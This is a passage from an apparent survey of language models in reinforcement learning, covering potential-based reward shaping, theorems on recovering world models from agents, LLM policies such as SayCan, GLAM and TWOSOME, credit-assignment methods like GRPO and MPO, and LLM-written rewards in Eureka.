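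A planner can exploit a world model in a similar way, as in the earlier example of the plan that skips the key. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) covers both problems with one theory and proves an impossibility result for world models that is similar to the one for rewards. The theory has no counterpart to the guarantee for finite sets of policies, so limiting a planner to a short list of candidate plans does not solve the problem in general.

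### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

There is one way to add hints to a reward without creating profitable loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, start with a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that represents how promising it is. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, the discounted bonuses add up to

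γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀) and a final term γᵀΦ(s_T), which shrinks to zero as T grows if Φ is bounded. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies and the best policy stay the same.

In the small grid, let Φ be 0.1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. Dropping it gives 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is worth −0.099 after one step of discounting. The pick-up-and-drop loop therefore has a return of 0, compared with about 3.2 under the simple bonus. Standing still with the key gives 0.099 − 0.1 = −0.001 per step, so waiting is slightly penalized.

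The proof holds only if the potential Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, including at a time limit. Otherwise the leftover term rewards the agent for ending in a state with high potential, such as holding the key in front of the door.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other transformation of the reward, apart from rescaling, can change the best policy in some MDP. A designer who knows nothing about T therefore has to use this form to guarantee that the best policy stays the same, though one who knows more about the MDP may have other options.

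This suggests asking a language model for Φ instead of a bonus. The model rates how promising each state is, and a fixed line of code turns the ratings into F. Bad ratings can then slow learning, or mislead a learner that stops before it reaches the optimum, but they can't change the optimum. The best choice of Φ is V*. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that every state then has an optimal value of zero under the shaped reward. An optimal action has an expected shaped reward of zero and any other action has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. When value estimates are used this way, the agent no longer has a reason to wait at the open door.

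Shaping can only preserve a true reward that already exists. In DoorKey, the environment rewards the agent for reaching the goal, so the language model only has to add hints. If the environment has no such reward, the language model has to write R itself, and no choice of potential will correct an error in R.

### How each role constrains the others

The transition function, the reward and the policy are related. Planning computes the best policy from the transition function and the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the transition function and the policy to estimate the reward that the policy optimizes.

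The inverse problem of inferring a reward from behaviour usually has many solutions. Shaping with any potential Φ leaves the best policies unchanged, so watching an optimal agent in one environment can't distinguish R from R + F. A constant reward also fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. A developer who infers a reward from a language model's actions should therefore expect many rewards to fit, though observing the model in several environments can narrow them down.

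Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, filled in the third direction, from a policy and its goals to the transition function. (The conference proceedings list the work as *General agents need world models*.) They consider an agent that takes a goal as input and returns actions. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent fails at a rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. If that holds for all goals up to depth n, its policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

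√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

The estimate comes from the agent's choices between two outcomes. Suppose a faulty lock opens with probability 0.7 and then resets. The agent has to turn the key many times, and its first move commits it to either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes". A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, and it switches when k divided by the number of attempts is near the true success rate. An observer can therefore estimate the probability by varying k and watching only the first move. For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07.

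The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must see the full state and act deterministically, and every state must be reachable from every other. The DoorKey grid fails this last condition because an agent that has unlocked the door can't lock it again.

Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing can be learned about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next state, so deeper goals are essential. Even with deep goals, the relative error can be large for rare transitions. They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the recovered model still had a low average error that shrank roughly as 1/√n.

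### Replies to the theorem

The strongest assumption is that the agent does well on every goal, and Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that real agents can't meet it. They proved that a suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 once the goals are deep enough. This undercuts the idea that increasing n lets us recover an arbitrarily accurate model from a mediocre agent. However, their proof doesn't cover agents that also use their history, which the original theorem allows and which a language model does when its prompt includes past actions.

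Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. For the faulty lock, again with a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, their error bound is about 0.03. Part of the bound depends on δ and doesn't disappear as n grows. The certification algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent in an environment the tester already understands but can't discover unknown dynamics.

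Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses average loss instead of the worst case. If an agent's average loss over a specified set of bets is low, its policy gives an approximate transition model, even if it sometimes acts at random. When the agent sees only part of the state, Nayebi proves that it must remember whatever distinctions the bets require. These results cover only what the bets test, so an agent that does well on bets about doors may know nothing about keys.

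Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the recovery itself to random policies and partly hidden states, for failure rates below one half. Cifuentes explains that the result holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline. Only the agent's first move requires knowledge of the probability. After that, the agent can act at random until it has tried the action often enough, and it may succeed without noticing. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an agent that sees nothing could be optimal without knowing the environment. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking time might also make the theorem false.

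These results don't show how an agent uses the information in its policy. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with a world model. A language model that is a good policy also may not answer well when a prompt asks for the next state, because the theorem extracts the world model from many choices between goals rather than from a description. An agent can also know the dynamics and still plan badly.

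### Applying the bounds to language models

The bounds need a value of ε that holds in every state, and nobody has one for a language model. Even in principle, ε may not be small. A language model that always gives its most likely answer is either right or wrong in a given state, so the probability of a wrong action there is 0 or 1. Similarly, if the true next state is certain and the world model predicts a different one with certainty, the L1 distance is 2, the largest possible. One such mistake, such as the one about the locked door, makes the standard bound useless for the whole environment.

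Versions based on average error are more realistic. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes one with two terms: the model's average error on the recorded data, and the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy being evaluated. The second term explains how a world model can score well on recorded transitions and still mislead a planner. The planner searches for plans that seem better than the recorded behaviour, so it tends to move into states with little recorded data. Experiments with language models as world models have measured how predictions drift over long rollouts.

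Worst-case bounds can also far overstate the loss, because most mistakes don't cause total failure. In the small DoorKey grid, a wrong turn adds two steps and lowers the return from 0.865 to 0.831. If the policy makes a wrong turn with probability 0.01 at each of the eight steps, the expected loss is about 0.003. For a single choice between two actions, Nayebi shows that the relative loss is exactly the probability of choosing the worse action times the gap between their success rates, divided by the higher rate. An agent that picks the worse action 10% of the time loses 3.3% if the rates are 0.9 and 0.6, and almost nothing if they are nearly equal. Accuracy on individual moves is therefore a poor guide to return unless the tester also knows which mistakes lower the return most and which the agent can undo.

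*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to language models that choose which of several machine-learning programs to keep. One method predicts how each program would run and then judges the prediction. If the prediction for each of H stages is off by at most ε (half the L1 distance), the error in a program's estimated score is at most Hε plus the error of the judge. The bound grows linearly with H because the program is scored only once, at the end. With 50 stages and ε = 0.01, the bound on the error from prediction alone is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large to separate most programs.

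They also proved that a selector which first predicts the run can't beat the best selector that chooses directly from the same inputs, because the prediction is computed from those inputs and adds no evidence. This limits what a language model can gain from simulating the future in its own text. But the theorem compares ideal selectors, and a real model may still choose better after working through the steps because the extra computation helps it use its inputs.

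In one set of tests, a model trained to pick the winner directly was right on 79.4% of 12,438 program pairs. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, two general-purpose models from late 2025, reasoned about how the programs would run and were right 58.8% and 61.5% of the time. Most of this gap could be due to training rather than the choice of role, since the direct model had learned from 5,000 pairs with known results and scored only 54.5% before that training.

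## Experiments with the language model as policy

Every experiment with a language model as policy needs a rule for converting text into legal actions, and the choice of rule can change the results considerably.

### From text to action

The simplest way to get an action from a language model is to let it write freely and then search the output for one. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) prompts the model to reason step by step and then write one admissible action between a pair of tags. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) searched for the pattern `ACTION=X`. If the output contained no valid action, their system took a random one, and during training it also subtracted 5 from the reward. Free generation lets the model reason before it acts, but a low score may mean that the model chose badly or that it ignored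 the format.

Alternatively, the system can score a list of legal actions, as SayCan does. It appends each action's name to the prompt and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the name's tokens. Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all legal actions gives a policy. This policy always chooses a legal action, but the model has to process every action's name at every step. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) considered adding a new output layer with one output per action, which needs only one pass per step. They chose scoring because it uses what the model learned about words in pretraining and works with any list of actions.

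Scoring an action by the product of its token probabilities has a bias against long names, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Suppose the right action is "pick up the tomato" and the model gives each of its four words a probability of 0.5, while it gives each of the three words in a wrong action, "serve the dish", a probability of 0.45. The products are 0.063 and 0.091, so the policy prefers the wrong action. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) corrected this by dividing the log-probability by the number of words, which amounts to comparing 0.5 with 0.45.

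Dividing a word's log-probability by its number of tokens overcorrects for length. For example, the model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". Hardly any other continuation of "ch" makes sense, so "op" follows with a probability of about 0.95. If "ch" has a probability of 0.1, the whole word also has a probability of about 0.1, but the geometric mean over its two tokens is 0.31.

The listed actions can also be larger than single movements. For example, a robot may have pretrained skills such as "find a sponge", each with a controller that runs for many steps. Alternatively, the model can write a program that picks the actions, sometimes after reading the environment's source code, so no conversion is needed while the agent acts.

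### SayCan: useful skills and possible skills

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a list of skills, each with a short description, a controller and a value function. They trained the value functions with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without discounting, the value of a state is then the probability that the skill will succeed from there. Given an instruction, their system SayCan works as follows:

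1. The language model scores each skill's description as the next step of a plan.
2. The value function estimates each skill's chance of success from the current state.
3. The system multiplies the two numbers and selects the skill with the highest product.
4. The robot runs that skill, and the system adds its description to the prompt.
5. The loop repeats until the system selects "done".

Suppose a user asks for an apple while the robot faces an empty counter. The language model might give 0.6 to "pick up the apple" and 0.3 to "find an apple". If their chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple first.

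The multiplication treats the language model's score as the probability that a skill would help with the task if it succeeded. This is an approximation, because the score measures how likely a piece of text is, which also depends on its wording.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, using PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of the instructions, and the robot successfully carried out 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When they removed the value functions and relied on the language model's scores alone, the share of correct plans fell to 67%.

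Another version without value functions let PaLM write freely and matched each line to the most similar skill. It planned 74% of instructions correctly, so scoring a fixed list of skills was no better than free text in this test. SayCan's advantage came from the value functions' estimates of success. These estimates helped most on 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation. SayCan planned 64% of those correctly, compared with 18% for scoring alone and 36% for free text.

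The language model caused 65% of the remaining errors, often by ending a long plan too early. SayCan also gave the language model no direct feedback when a skill failed. The prompt listed the skill as completed either way, and only the next set of success estimates could reflect the failure.

### Fine-tuning the policy: GLAM and TWOSOME

SayCan's language model was frozen, so it couldn't learn from its mistakes. Carta and colleagues' method, GLAM, trains the language model on the rewards its own actions earn. They used the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 in BabyAI-Text, a version of a MiniGrid-based environment that describes the agent's view in sentences. The tasks included going to an object, putting one object next to another and unlocking a door, all in a room with eight irrelevant objects. The model scored each of six possible actions, and PPO updated its weights.

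GLAM succeeded in 80% of episodes after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A conventional text-game agent with about a million parameters and a version of Flan-T5 without pretraining both stayed below 20% after 1.5 million steps. A PPO agent that received symbols instead of sentences almost reached 40%. Adding useless actions such as "sleep" slowed the other agents but not GLAM, probably because the model quickly learned to ignore them.

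Carta and colleagues then tested GLAM with different wording. Its success rate fell by only 13% when they gave objects invented names such as "faze dax", but by 87% when they replaced the action names with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward". On a simple navigation task translated into French, the agent succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random actions. The skill it learned in training therefore carried over to new object names but depended heavily on the exact names of the actions.

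On the navigation task, GLAM also outperformed behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions. GLAM reached a success rate of 82% after 400,000 steps, while a Flan-T5 model trained on the same number of steps from a perfect scripted player reached 73%. A likely reason is that the scripted player made no mistakes, so the cloned model never learned how to recover from its own.

Tan and colleagues' system, TWOSOME, applies PPO to LLaMA-7B. The model's original seven billion weights stay frozen, and training changes only 4.2 million added weights and a value estimator. In Overcooked, a cooking game in which the agent sees only part of the kitchen, TWOSOME learned the best policy for a tomato salad from 10,000 samples and for a tomato-lettuce salad from 80,000. A conventional PPO agent settled on worse policies in both tasks, and took more than 500,000 steps to do so in the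 second. Without the length correction, TWOSOME's training progressed quickly at first and then collapsed in three of the four tasks.

The other two tasks were in VirtualHome, a simulated house. The conventional PPO agent learned nothing there until Tan and colleagues removed irrelevant actions from its list. It then learned to heat a pancake, but it did not learn the second task, preparing snacks and turning on the television, which requires putting something down to free a hand. TWOSOME learned both. After training on one task, it could also do the other. It succeeded 97% of the time on the television task, which the untrained model could hardly do.

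These gains are in environment steps, not computation. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that training a PPO agent from scratch takes far less time and computation than fine-tuning a language model. Saving steps matters most where they are hard to collect, as with a physical robot, and much less in a fast simulator.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

GLAM and TWOSOME act through short action names. Newer agents write out their reasoning and then call a tool or give a command, over many turns. Let hₜ be everything the agent has seen and written before turn t, and let aₜ be its output in that turn, consisting of tokens aₜ₁, aₜ₂ and so on. The objective J(θ) = E[R(τ)] is the expected reward R of a whole episode τ for a model with weights θ, and its gradient is

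∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Σᵢ Aₜᵢ ∇ log π(aₜᵢ | hₜ, aₜ₁ … aₜ,ᵢ₋₁) ]

The sums cover only the tokens the model wrote, since the environment produces the rest. As before, the advantage Aₜᵢ measures how much better the result was than expected, and determines whether training makes a token more or less likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out that in ordinary language model training, the whole response is a single step. An agent, by contrast, acts many times and sees only part of the environment.

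PPO limits how far each update can move the policy. Let ρ be a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A )

With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising the probability ratio ρ above 1.2 does not increase the objective further. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced this limit because the unclipped objective leads to excessively large updates. To estimate the advantage A, PPO normally trains a critic, a second network that predicts the value of each state.

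*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the critic. GRPO runs a group of episodes on the same task and computes the advantage (R − μ)/σ described earlier, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight episodes succeed with a reward of 1 and the other six fail with a reward of 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an episode gets the same advantage, as *Self-Credit* (2026) notes.

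This makes credit assignment difficult. If the agent in the key-and-door grid fetches the key, opens the door and then wanders around until time runs out, GRPO gives −0.58 to every token, including those the agent wrote to fetch the key. Over enough episodes the error averages out, because successful episodes always include fetching the key. But the number of episodes needed grows with the length of the task. Schmied and colleagues estimate that an agent that writes 500 tokens in each of 50 steps produces 25,000 tokens for a single reward.

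Training can also become unstable. *RAGEN* (2025) describes an "Echo Trap", in which the variation in rewards collapses and the gradients spike. Filtering the episodes and adding a critic helped stabilize training. Without more detailed rewards, the agents hardly learned to reason and fell back on shallow strategies. Even so, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that methods without a critic dominate current practice and that nearly all methods assign credit using the full return.

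### Assigning credit to turns

One way to tell good turns from bad is to compare different actions from the same state. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), or GiGPO, looks for comparable states across the episodes of a group and compares what happened after each. This needs no extra episodes, but *TreeHCA* (2026) argues that the sampled episodes may contain few alternatives at the moments that matter most. *RTPO* (2026) instead generates several new continuations from one state. This requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is usually possible in a simulator but often not on a live website.

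Researchers often test these methods on ALFWorld, a household simulator with text commands. A typical set-up, from *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), allows 50 actions per episode and gives a reward of 10 for success, 0 for failure and −0.1 for each invalid action. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GRPO succeeded in 75.8% of tasks, GiGPO in 85.5%, a later variant of GiGPO in 87.8% and the proposed method in 90.1%. Most of the improvement over GRPO thus came from the comparison of states that GiGPO introduced, and the rest from later refinements.

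A language model can also estimate an agent's progress. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching a document collection. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of the correct answer given the transcript so far. Let dₖ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls, plus a small constant. The value of the transcript is log(d₀/dₖ), and the reward for each call is the change in this value. For example, a call that halves d receives a reward of log 2, while a search that leaves d unchanged receives zero.

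The intermediate values cancel when these changes are added up, leaving the last value minus the first, as in potential-based shaping. An agent therefore can't increase its total by adding pointless searches. But the last value isn't zero, so the proof that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't apply, and Tao and colleagues keep the final result as part of the training signal. Their full method also averages each call's credit with that of the next few calls. This rewards a search that leads to a useful page later, but makes the cancellation inexact.

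Training with TRACE raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, from 7.2% to 35.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions. Plain GRPO has produced gains of similar size on the same benchmark, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from assigning credit to individual turns.

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, returned to the critic. They examined a critic's predictions in 2,048 episodes and found that differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variance within an episode. Their method (MPO) therefore assigns credit to turns first. If V is the critic's prediction at the start of each turn, the advantage of turn t is

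Aₜ = δₜ + λAₜ₊₁, where δₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

In the last turn, the final reward replaces Vₜ₊₁. Suppose each stage takes one turn, and the critic gives a 0.3 chance of success at the start of the grid, 0.6 once the agent has the key and 0.8 once the door is open. The agent then wanders and fails. With λ = 0, the advantages are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.8, so only the wandering is penalized. With λ = 1, they are −0.3, −0.6 and −0.8, because each turn is compared with the final result. Raising λ shifts reliance from the critic, which may be wrong, to the final result, which also reflects mistakes in other turns. Ren and colleagues used λ = 0.8.

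If the decay applied to every token instead, even a λ of 0.95 would compound to about 10⁻¹¹ over a 500-token turn. Early turns would then depend entirely on the critic's predictions. MPO uses token-level decay only within a turn, to work out which tokens deserve more credit than the turn's average. It computes PPO's ratio ρ for the whole turn rather than for each token.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents based on Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved in one attempt. GAIA contains questions for a general assistant, and Automation Bench checks whether the agent has left its environment in the required state. SAO is another recent method with a critic.

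| Training method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | Automation Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
| GRPO | 39.3 | 33.9 | 4.3 |
| PPO | 40.9 | 31.7 | 11.7 |
| SAO | 43.8 | 35.6 | 12.1 |
| MPO, same credit for all tokens in a turn | 41.8 | 34.2 | Not reported |
| MPO, ratio for each token | 45.7 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
| MPO | 48.1 | 39.5 | 13.3 |

On Automation Bench, the largest difference is between GRPO and the methods with a critic. On BrowseComp-Plus, MPO beats PPO by about seven points, but by only one point if all the tokens in a turn get the same credit, so most of the gain depends on assigning credit to tokens as well as turns. Ren and colleagues trained each method once per model size and reported its best checkpoint, so small differences may be noise. *VETTA* (2026) also learns separate values for turns and tokens, and reached 84.9% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with a three-billion-parameter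 model.

More precise credit doesn't always help. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) studies agents that use tools to change a database or file system, where a program checks only the final state. In 98% of episodes, measurable progress occurred in a single turn, when the agent wrote its changes. A method that rewards measurable progress therefore gives no credit to the earlier turns in which the agent looked up what to write. Spreading the final reward evenly over all turns worked better. TRACE avoids this problem in search tasks because its measure of progress rises when the agent finds information, but it requires the correct answer during training.

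### What fine-tuning changes

A higher success rate doesn't show which decisions improved. Schmied and colleagues studied this with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with an unknown average reward. Nothing else changes, so the problem tests only whether the agent balances trying new buttons against pressing the best one so far.

In a task with ten buttons, Gemma2 models with nine and 27 billion parameters tried only 65% of the buttons in 50 steps, and the model with two billion tried 40%. The models settled early on whichever button had given the highest reward so far. The smallest model also tended to repeat the most frequent action in its prompt, even if that action gave a low reward.

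Schmied and colleagues then asked the 27-billion-parameter model to apply a standard algorithm, UCB, which adds a bonus to the average reward of rarely tried buttons. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations, but after a correct calculation it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best button among those it had already tried. The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

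Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning raised the share of buttons the smallest model tried by about 12 percentage points. A bonus for trying new buttons raised it further, from 50% to 70%. In tic-tac-toe, the same model's average return against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, and it learned to draw against a strong search program. Whether training closed the knowing-doing gap is less clear, because the main experiments measure the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, without fine-tuning, but fine-tune the two smaller ones.

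In another test, the system first tried every button for the 27-billion-parameter model, which then performed almost as well as UCB. This suggests that the model's weakness was in collecting information about the buttons rather than in using it.

The models that failed were released in 2024, so their failures are not evidence about current models. The 2026 results on ALFWorld and Sokoban show that even small models can learn to complete long tasks. However, those models were tested on the same kind of task they were trained on, so the results don't show whether a model would explore a new environment well without such training.

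In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared individual decisions by Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO. One of their environments was FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice, where they could calculate the exact value of every move. When both versions of the model were given the same state, the trained one made the better choice in only 42.8% of cases. On a programming task the figure was 46.8%. During training on that task, the reward for whole episodes rose while the average quality of single steps fell.

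The trained model was better than the untrained one at recovering from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action, the trained model made the better next choice in about two thirds of cases on both tasks. From those states, it succeeded in 51.3% of FrozenLake episodes, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model. This supports the earlier theoretical point that accuracy on individual moves is a poor guide to return.

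Recovery takes extra turns, and the trained model's advantage shrank or reversed under a tight limit on turns. Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by varying the limit during training. The result matters most for tasks such as changing a financial record, where the agent may have no chance to correct a mistake.

### Prompts, action lists and prior exposure

The clearest comparisons start from the same model and change only the training method, as in the tests on ALFWorld and BrowseComp-Plus. Comparisons with conventional agents change several things at once. For example, GLAM's language model had hundreds of times as many parameters as the text-game agent. The version of Flan-T5 without pretraining also used a new output layer instead of scoring action names. Carta and colleagues tested another version without pretraining that kept the scoring, and it failed too, so pretraining probably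 explains most of the pretrained model's advantage.

Giving an agent a list of available actions solves part of the task for it. SayCan's model did not have to work out what the robot could do, and GLAM's prompts listed the available actions. In Schmied and colleagues' tic-tac-toe experiment, the model needed the legal moves in its prompt to play well. The score of an agent given such a list can't be compared directly with the score of one that has to discover which actions are available.

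Prompts can also steer the choice between actions. Tan and colleagues advise mentioning the objects involved in preferred actions several times, because language models tend to repeat words from the prompt. If the prompt gives the task as making a tomato salad, "pick up the tomato" starts with a high probability. Some of the knowledge then comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Tan and colleagues also compared the trained and untrained models with the same prompt, which removes this advantage from the measured gain from training.

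Prior exposure to a benchmark is hard to rule out. ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop often used alongside it, were public before developers trained the Qwen2.5 models that many of these experiments use. Their training data may therefore include descriptions of the tasks, or even solutions. Such exposure affects all methods that start from the same model, so it matters less when comparing GRPO with GiGPO than when comparing a language model with an agent trained from scratch. GLAM's invented object names make memorized answers less useful, but the rules of the environment stay the same. A stronger test would also change the rules, for example by having keys lock doors instead of opening them.

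## Experiments with the language model as reward designer

People usually write reward functions by trial and error. They draft a function, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and revise. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported working this way, and 89% said their own rewards were suboptimal. A language model can write the reward function instead, or judge the agent's progress itself.

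### Four forms of reward

The simplest method is to give the language model the goal and the history so far and ask it to score each step, for instance between 0 and 1.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, measured how accurate such scores are. They collected 2,454 sequences of actions and observations from five text environments, including ALFWorld, and paired successful sequences with failures by an agent that acted at random. They measured error as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and true rewards. The error is 0 when the two are perfectly correlated and 0.707 when they are uncorrelated. Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, had an error of 0.424 when it answered without reasoning first, compared with 0.540 for a baseline whose score simply rises over time.

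A reward model trained for the purpose can do better, but only in environments similar to those it was trained on. One that Shen and colleagues trained on ALFWorld had an error of 0.212 there and between 0.41 and 0.62 in the other four environments.

The language model can also pick the better of two observations. The formula mentioned earlier for learning a reward from such preferences is called the Bradley–Terry model:

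P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = exp r(o₁) / (exp r(o₁) + exp r(o₂))

Suppose a reward network r currently gives 1.5 to the message "The door opens" and 0.5 to "You bump into a wall". The formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, that the door message is preferred. If the language model picked the door message, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the two rewards. If it picked the wall message, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap. If it picks the door message in 80% of comparisons, the gap settles at log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

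The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward fits the choices equally well. The size of a difference reflects how consistently the language model prefers one observation, not how much better that observation is. If the model always picks the door, the formula puts no limit on the difference. The designer therefore has to rescale the rewards before training an agent on them. This form also requires recorded observations that cover the situations the agent will meet later.

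A reward program, as explained earlier, needs named state variables but no further calls to the language model while the agent trains.

The last form compares embeddings, the vectors that a neural network computes for an image or a text. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the embedding f(o) of the observation and the embedding g(l) of the goal description:

r(o) = f(o)·g(l) / (‖f(o)‖ ‖g(l)‖)

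*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes a system that does this with CLIP and camera images. The system needs no state variables, but its encoder must place states closer to the goal when they are closer to completing the task. General-purpose encoders are not guaranteed to do so.

Shen and colleagues' own system, StateFactory, applies the same idea to text. A language model rewrites the observation and the goal as lists of objects with attributes. For each object in the goal, the system finds the best match in the current state and multiplies the similarity of the names by the average similarity of the attributes. Suppose the goal is a hot mug in the cabinet, and the mug is hot but still on the counter. If the similarities are 1 for the name, 1 for the temperature and 0.3 for the location, the reward is 0.65.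 StateFactory's error was 8% lower than that of direct scoring, a modest gain for a method that also calls a language model at every step.

### Eureka: a search over reward programs

Eureka automates the designer's whole cycle of drafting, training and revising. It uses GPT-4 and works as follows:

1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and action variables, leaving out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code and a description of the task.
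2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward programs. Each program returns the total reward and the value of each of its components.
3. The system trains a policy with PPO on each program that runs, then scores the policy with a fitness function F, a separate measure of success.
4. The system adds the best program to the prompt, together with the values of F and of every component at intervals during training.
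5. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of that program, and the cycle repeats.

A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, which makes up to 400 programs.

The component values help because GPT-4 can't tell from F alone what caused a failure. If one component stays flat throughout training, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only F, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 programs also did better than a single round of 32, so revising a good program was more useful than generating more first drafts.

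One example is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object. An early version added the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which rewarded the hand for staying away. A revision replaced d with exp(−10d), which is highest when the finger is close. Another revision added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but the penalty shrinks as the speed increases. For speeds v above 0.5, the program subtracts 0.2 × exp(−5(v − 0.5)), which is almost zero at v = 1.5. A reader can spot this mistake in the program, but F would not reveal it as long as the policy succeeded.

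The tests covered 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the simulator IsaacGym and included walking and flying. The other 20 used a pair of robot hands, for example to pass an object from one hand to the other. The human baseline was the reward functions written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Ma and colleagues trained all the final policies with PPO settings that suited these human rewards.

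Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine IsaacGym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The paper's abstract says Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of tasks, but that figure includes ties. The average normalized improvement was 52%. For the IsaacGym tasks, the normalized score is (E − S)/|H − S|, where E, H and S are the results of training on Eureka's reward, the human reward and F itself. If S is 2, H is 6 and E is 8, the score is 1.5. When the human reward barely improves on F, the denominator is small, so that task can have a large effect on the average.

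GPT-4's first-round programs were worse on average than the human ones and overtook them only after several revisions. Eureka also selected its programs with the same F later used to evaluate them. The comparison is still a fair test of the complete system, since human designers also revise their rewards, but much of Eureka's advantage comes from trying hundreds of programs.

That advantage depends on two things that many problems lack. The first is a fast simulator. IsaacGym speeds up training up to 1,000-fold, whereas training 400 policies on a physical robot would be impractical.

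The other is F, which for the two-handed tasks only checks whether the task succeeded, so it is easy to write but hard to learn from. For "run well", even writing F is hard. Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe what to change, and GPT-4 used this feedback to revise the reward. The resulting policy ran more slowly than the one optimized for F, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

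### DrEureka on a real robot

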